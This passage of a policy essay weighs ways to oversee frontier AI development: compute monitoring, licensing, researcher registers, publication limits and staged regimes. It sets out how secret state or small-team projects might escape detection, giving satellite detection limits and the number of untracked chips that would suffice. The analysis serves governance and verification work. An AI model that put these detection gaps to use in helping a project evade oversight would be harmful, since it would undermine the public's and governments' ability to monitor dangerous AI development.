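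American and European export rules exempt public information. This exemption is hard to avoid, because a government can't call back a paper that thousands of people have read. But it means officials have to act before publication, when few people know a result is important.

A voluntary agreement to keep a method secret would need nearly everyone to join. In 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to defeat Leo Szilard's attempt to have physicists withhold their results on nuclear fission. Suppose ten laboratories know a method and each has a 90% chance of keeping it secret for a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it secret is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

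Limits on publication also make oversight harder. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research gives outsiders some view of what laboratories are working on. If researchers stop publishing, a government that follows papers to find promising work will lose track of it. Researchers could instead report important results to the government in confidence, much as cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA. The government would then have to protect those reports from theft, since together they would be very valuable.

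### Controls on researchers

Governments and employers already restrict what some researchers may share and where they may work. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, even if both people are in California. The list of controlled technologies covers chipmaking far more fully than AI training methods. The rule also exempts published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish.

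Extending the rule to training methods would disrupt the leading American laboratories. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, compared with 37% from the United States. A company that kept those from China away from its best methods would lose much of their work.

Employers can also use non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a time after they leave. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed clauses of up to a year on some staff in Britain, and paid them while they waited. A year can be long enough for a researcher's knowledge to become outdated. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, the methods the researcher remembers will be a tenth as efficient as the newest ones after a year. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic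 and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce such clauses.

China has reportedly restricted travel as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Such limits may keep methods inside China, but they don't slow the research.

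### How many people a register would cover

The interviews in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further. Their burden depends on how many people could advance frontier AI. Reuters reported in 2025 that industry estimates of the number of elite researchers ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand, which is consistent with the drafters' figure of hundreds.

Suppose officials interview everyone on the register four times a year, and one interviewer can prepare, hold and write up four interviews a week for 46 weeks, or 184 a year. The group sizes below are round numbers based on Scher and colleagues' estimates.

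| Who is on the register | People | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Those critical to the most advanced models | 500 | 11 |
| Technical staff at the top companies | 5,000 | 110 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 | 1,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 3 million | 65,000 |

The first two groups are small enough for a modest agency to watch, and doing so could expose a secret megaproject. Barnett suggests that a government would have trouble recruiting top researchers for a hidden programme without anyone noticing. Monitoring would reveal such a programme only if countries share their registers or watch each other's researchers, because a government running one would not report itself.

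Past cases add to the worry that a small team would include nobody from the first three groups. Szilard had thought about chain reactions for longer than anyone, but in 1939 he had no job or home. The three physicists at Livermore had just finished their doctorates. A register long enough to include people like them would consist mostly of people with nothing to report and would need more interviewers than the FBI has employees.

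Interviewers would also have to recognise an important answer. The NSA's experts read Rivest's proposal and missed its importance, and the Berkeley physicists missed the importance of their own discovery. A researcher might tell an official everything about a new learning method without either of them realising what it could do.

### Hiring, emigration and civil liberties

AI companies hire heavily from each other, and their former employees often start new ones. Trade secret law forbids departing employees to take documents or use specific secrets, but it lets them use their general skill and experience. A court would struggle to separate a secret from the judgement of someone who had spent two years learning which ideas fail. A secret known at first to a dozen people can therefore reach several companies even if no one takes any documents.

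Barnett warns that interviews and tracking would stop working if researchers moved to countries that refused to take part. Harsh controls could encourage researchers to leave. Fermi left Italy because of Fascist race laws that affected his wife, and then helped the United States build the atomic bomb. In 1950 American officials accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. They kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles.

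In the United States, free speech law limits the government's power to block publication. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's reporter had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. It would probably have more trouble suppressing a paper on a learning algorithm whose danger was still disputed than it had with an article on hydrogen bombs.

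Secrecy is hardest on young researchers, who need publications to find jobs. Szilard suggested paying them extra for their silence. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit. Both ideas would be cheap to copy in AI, at least for academics, but a company founder with a valuable method would want far more than a salary supplement.

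Governments have more influence over research that they pay for. A neuroscientist who found something like Byrnes's brain algorithm might well depend on public grants, and a funding agency could require a review before publication, as the US government has done for dangerous viruses. Such a rule would cover some small teams that chip monitoring would miss, but not privately funded start-ups, and reviewers would have to recognise the idea's significance.

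Once AI agents do most of the research, inspectors would also need records of what the agents tried and found. A company that sells access to agents can keep such records, but a team that runs an open-weight model on its own chips can delete them.

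## How each regime performs in each scenario

The hardest case for an overseer is a small team that runs its own agents on its own chips and deletes the records, but governments may face easier ones. In a company megaproject, a firm like OpenAI or Google builds advanced AI in publicly known data centres. In a state megaproject, a government builds it, perhaps in secret, and other countries have to find out. A small team might rent or borrow a large cluster, such as 3,000 H100s for a few months, or it might need only about ten chips, as Byrnes expects.

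Each cell of the table shows whether overseers would detect the project and, after the slash, whether they could stop it. The ratings are judgements, and they assume laws that mostly don't exist yet, such as one requiring a chip registry.

| | Company megaproject | State megaproject | Small team, large rented cluster | Small team, few chips | Burden on people who pose no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
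| Compute monitoring | Yes / yes | Usually, if very large / only with sanctions or force | Yes, if providers report / yes | No / no | Low |
| Licensing | Yes / yes | No / no | Only with chip records or a tip / yes | No / only once found | Low with a high trigger, heavy for start-ups with a low one |
| Talent controls | Yes / slow it | Sometimes / no | Sometimes / slow it | Rarely / deter some people | High |
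| Publication limits | No / no | No / slow it a little | No / slow it | No / slow it if it needs others' results | High |
| Adaptation | Early warning from tests / no | No / no | No / no | No / no | Low, mostly a cost to taxpayers |

The company column is the least disputed. The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, whatever its legal basis for doing so. Publication limits would add little because the leading companies already keep their methods secret.

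Adaptation doesn't stop anyone, but it reduces the harm from misuse in all four cases. Scher and colleagues object that even where defenders eventually win, AI will probably be able to attack some critical systems for a period before anyone has hardened them. That is a good reason not to rely on adaptation alone, and also to start early, since the period will be shorter if most of the hardening is already done.

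### A state that hides its chips

A company can hardly hide a million chips from its own government. A state trying to hide ten thousand from its rivals would be harder to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide chip control into three jobs: tracking new chips, watching the chips in declared buildings and finding hidden ones. They expect tracking and watching to keep working even if small amounts of compute become dangerous, because few factories make the chips and inspectors can always cut the power to a building they know about. Finding hidden chips would fail first, because satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

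Sales records and company documents fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a particular company, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Intelligence agencies probably know more than Epoch AI, which works from public sources and looks mainly for large sites. Still, 1% of those 4.5 million chips would be 45,000, enough for a serious secret project.

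Such a project would need electricity, though not necessarily from the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much. Heat and people would be harder to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests infrared images, records from the firms that supply data centres, and checks for hidden rooms in buildings a state has declared.

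Employees may be a large secret project's greater weakness, because it needs hundreds of them and any one could talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding informants as the US financial regulator does, with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The regulator has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware there. This is encouraging for declared data centres, but the hardware can't monitor data centres that nobody has found.

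If other countries found a secret project, they could not turn to a regulator. The draft treaty's measures range from trade sanctions and visa bans to hacking the project, seizing its chips and launching military strikes. A nuclear-armed state might reasonably expect its rivals to stop well short of strikes.

### A team that rents its cluster

Cloud providers give overseers their best chance against a small team. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. There are surely more now, but the list is still short enough for providers to check. Providers can also cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government trying to stop someone who owns chips has to find the chips first.

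It may be hard to tell which customer to cut off, because a harmless start-up could order the same chips for the same three months. Tracking chip-hours and requiring licences are each of little use here alone. The provider can identify its large customers from their chip-hours, and a licence could then require those customers to explain their work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on following the rules, and argues that compliance would cost only a small fraction of development. That is true of the largest runs, but not of much smaller ones. If legal advice and safety tests cost $1 million, they would add less than 1% to the $140 million cost of renting compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but about 70% to the $1.4 million cost for a run of 10^24. A compute threshold low enough to include most small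 teams would therefore be expensive for harmless start-ups.

Borrowed chips are harder to track than rented ones because there is no bill showing who used them. A university might lend its cluster to a visiting researcher, or an employee might run a private experiment on their employer's machines. The owner's logs would record this use, but somebody would have to read them to notice it.

### A team with ten chips

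Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on AI research, and considers three kinds of offender: a state working in secret, a well-known company and a rogue academic. Chip monitoring is close to useless against the academic, because about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable".

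Other methods on the list could still work. Police could pose as recruiters for an illegal project and see who applies. Judges could authorise searches, which might turn up notes and experiment logs, since research is hard to do without writing things down. Some offenders would also give themselves away, because people who break a rule out of conviction may want to publish.

A ban might do more by deterring people than by catching them. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If a discovery takes a fixed amount of work, one that would take five years at today's level of effort would then take 50 to 500 years.

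A ban could remove nearly all the effort in the field while leaving much of the effort that matters in Byrnes's scenario, where a small team makes the breakthrough. Most of today's effort depends on large companies, which would obey the law, and on investors, who would take their money elsewhere. Eight people with an unfashionable idea may not need a large company or investors. They might not know that the ban covers them, since a neuroscientist who studies how the cortex learns may not think of that as AI research.

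Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to combine compute caps with legal restrictions to slow algorithmic progress significantly. To slow a team with ten chips, they would need very tight caps and a long register of researchers, and both measures would mostly restrict people who pose no threat.

### How long compute monitoring suffices

Suppose that governments register every cluster above 16 H100s, the limit in the draft treaty, and that somebody runs exactly 16 for a year. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, they deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, some 500 times less than 10^26. As algorithms and data improve, that gap closes after

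years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the compute needed)

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, this gives ln 500 ÷ ln 3, or about 5.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for clusters of other sizes and for faster falls, up to the highest rate Barnett cites. In every row, the cluster runs for a year and must match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Largest cluster that overseers miss | Gap today | 3-fold fall per year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
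|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 8,000-fold | 8.2 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 80-fold | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 8-fold | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 10,000 | None | Already closed | Already closed | Already closed |

The bottom row matters most for a secret state project. A cluster at the limit of what satellites reliably detect could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in under ten months with today's methods, so overseers who relied on satellites alone would have no safety margin. They can cover the clusters in the 16-chip row only with sales records, informants and a register of small clusters.

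The times are longer if much of the progress depends on scale, because a team limited to 16 chips gets only the part of each improvement that works on small runs. For example, if half of a threefold yearly fall (on a log scale) came from growing scale, the team's yearly fall would be only √3, or about 1.7-fold, and it would need 11 years instead of 5.7.

Better chips would shorten the times. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite, the time for someone with a fixed budget and an undeclared cluster falls from 5.7 years to 4.3, and from 2.7 years to 2.3. The treaty limits total speed, so newer chips would not let anyone legally own more computing power, but they would make an illegal cluster easier to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so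 in five years a cluster of the same speed would use about a tenth of the electricity.

The number format also has a small effect. The treaty's drafters assume a faster, less precise format that would get about 2.5 times as much work out of the same chips, which shortens each time in the tenfold column by about five months.

A team could also adapt an existing model to a new purpose. Ansari notes that this process, called fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. If someone had already released a capable enough model, a team with a small cluster might be able to modify it years before they could train one from scratch.

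All these times are for matching a capability that someone has already demonstrated. A team that matched today's best model in 2029 would be three years behind the frontier, which might be enough to attack a power grid but probably not to overtake the leading companies. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to think this gap could shrink. If each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before, small models eventually get nearly as good as large ones, and limits on total compute would not keep frontier abilities rare. Epoch AI's scores for open-weight models don't show the gap closing yet.

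In the GPT-4-era interview with Heim, the programme's makers estimated that compute governance had "a decade or two" before home computers could train dangerous models. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, one H100 could match today's 10^26 FLOP run after about eight years. If Byrnes is right, there would be no delay, because the first team to find the method would already have enough chips.

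### Two ways to be wrong

A government that builds its oversight for megaprojects would monitor large clusters, license a few companies and leave everyone else alone. If a small team makes the breakthrough, officials will probably learn of it only once the system is running. The regime would have looked like a success until then, and officials may have no chance to correct the mistake.

Suppose the government instead prepares for small teams, by registering researchers, reviewing papers and searching for tiny clusters, and advanced AI turns out to need a million chips. The government would still know about the big companies, since it would be interviewing thousands of their staff. But without meters or inspectors in the data centres, it couldn't check what they said about a training run. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of researchers would be answering questions and waiting for permission to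 publish, with almost no gain in safety. People would notice this error every day and could campaign to end it, although governments don't always give up surveillance powers when the reason for them has gone.

A government could also have both regimes at once. The question is then whether the wide controls on researchers and papers are worth adding to the narrow ones on clusters and companies. In the simplest model, they are worth it if

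*p* × *d* × *H* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that a small team would otherwise build a dangerous system, *d* is the chance that the wide controls would stop it, *H* is the harm it would do and *B* is the burden of the controls. The percentages below are invented.

| Chance of a dangerous small-team project | Chance that wide controls stop it | Harm needed to justify the burden |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1,000 times the burden |
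| 2% | 25% | 200 times |
| 20% | 5% | 100 times |
| 20% | 25% | 20 times |

If wide controls cost the world $20 billion a year for ten years, including the value of the research that people gave up, the burden would be $200 billion. The harm required would then be $4 trillion in the bottom row, roughly a year's output of Japan, and $200 trillion in the top row, well over a year's output of the whole world.

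For someone who thinks the harm could be human extinction, every row passes. Scher and colleagues reason roughly this way when they call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. But with a harm that large, any measure with the slightest chance of working passes. A government still has to choose among measures, because the same money and political effort could go into chip monitoring or DNA screening.

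The choice then depends mostly on *d*, for which the evidence is weakest. *d* could even be negative if harsh controls drove researchers abroad or discouraged them from discussing their ideas with colleagues who would have seen the danger.

### Regimes that widen in stages

Governments could begin with large clusters and add wider controls later if the evidence changes. Scher and colleagues would phase in their own limit, with governments registering all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. Owners of small clusters could sell their chips to the government or move them to a monitored building, perhaps in return for cheap electricity.

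Most chips are in large clusters, so the early steps achieve a lot quickly. The 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, is a precedent. The drafters admit that a slow schedule also gives states more time to hide chips.

This timetable runs on fixed dates. A staged regime could instead widen when particular measurements change, as in these examples:

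| Signal | How to measure it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A small training run reaches a dangerous ability | Regular tests of models trained below the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| Open-weight models catch up faster | The lag on private tests of hacking and biology | Speed up patching and DNA screening |
| More chips go missing | Compare sales records with the register | Register smaller clusters |
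| A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute beats them | Private tests, plus reports of training compute | Extend reporting duties to small developers |
| Agents do most AI research unaided | Company reports, checked by auditors | Require records of what agents try |

The draft treaty already includes part of this. Its technical body would test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits still make sense. The body's director could tighten a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another proposed treaty, whose members would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a threshold that was right at one meeting could be ten times too high by the next.

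Unlike plans that lower their threshold, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising it over time so that the rules always cover just a few frontier systems. A rising threshold suits a government worried about whoever is furthest ahead, but a fixed danger, such as help with making a virus, calls for a falling one.

Critics worry that staged controls only ever grow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts how US export controls began by limiting China's access to a narrow range of products and within about two years became a framework for regulating large clusters and advanced models worldwide. One remedy would be to state in advance which measurements would lead to a control being relaxed, and to let each stage expire unless legislators renew it.

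The more serious objection is that the signal may come too late. Under the treaty's schedule, registering every cluster above 16 chips takes two years, so governments would have to start at least two years before such a cluster became dangerous. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that point is 5.7 years away, as the table above shows, and governments can wait 3.7 years before starting. If it falls tenfold a year, they can wait about eight months, and if it falls 60-fold, they should have started six months ago.

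It may also be unclear when to start. Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained. This is sensible advice for cheap measures such as tracking chips, but it is harder to follow for costly ones, because the same uncertainty could justify moving to the next stage at any time.

Governments can reduce the problem by passing the laws, training the inspectors and practising on volunteers before they need each stage. If preparation cut the two years to six months, they could wait 2.2 years instead of eight months at the tenfold rate. But most of the signals in the table come from companies that report their work, released models or bulk chip sales. A team that had ten chips and told nobody would produce none of those signals.
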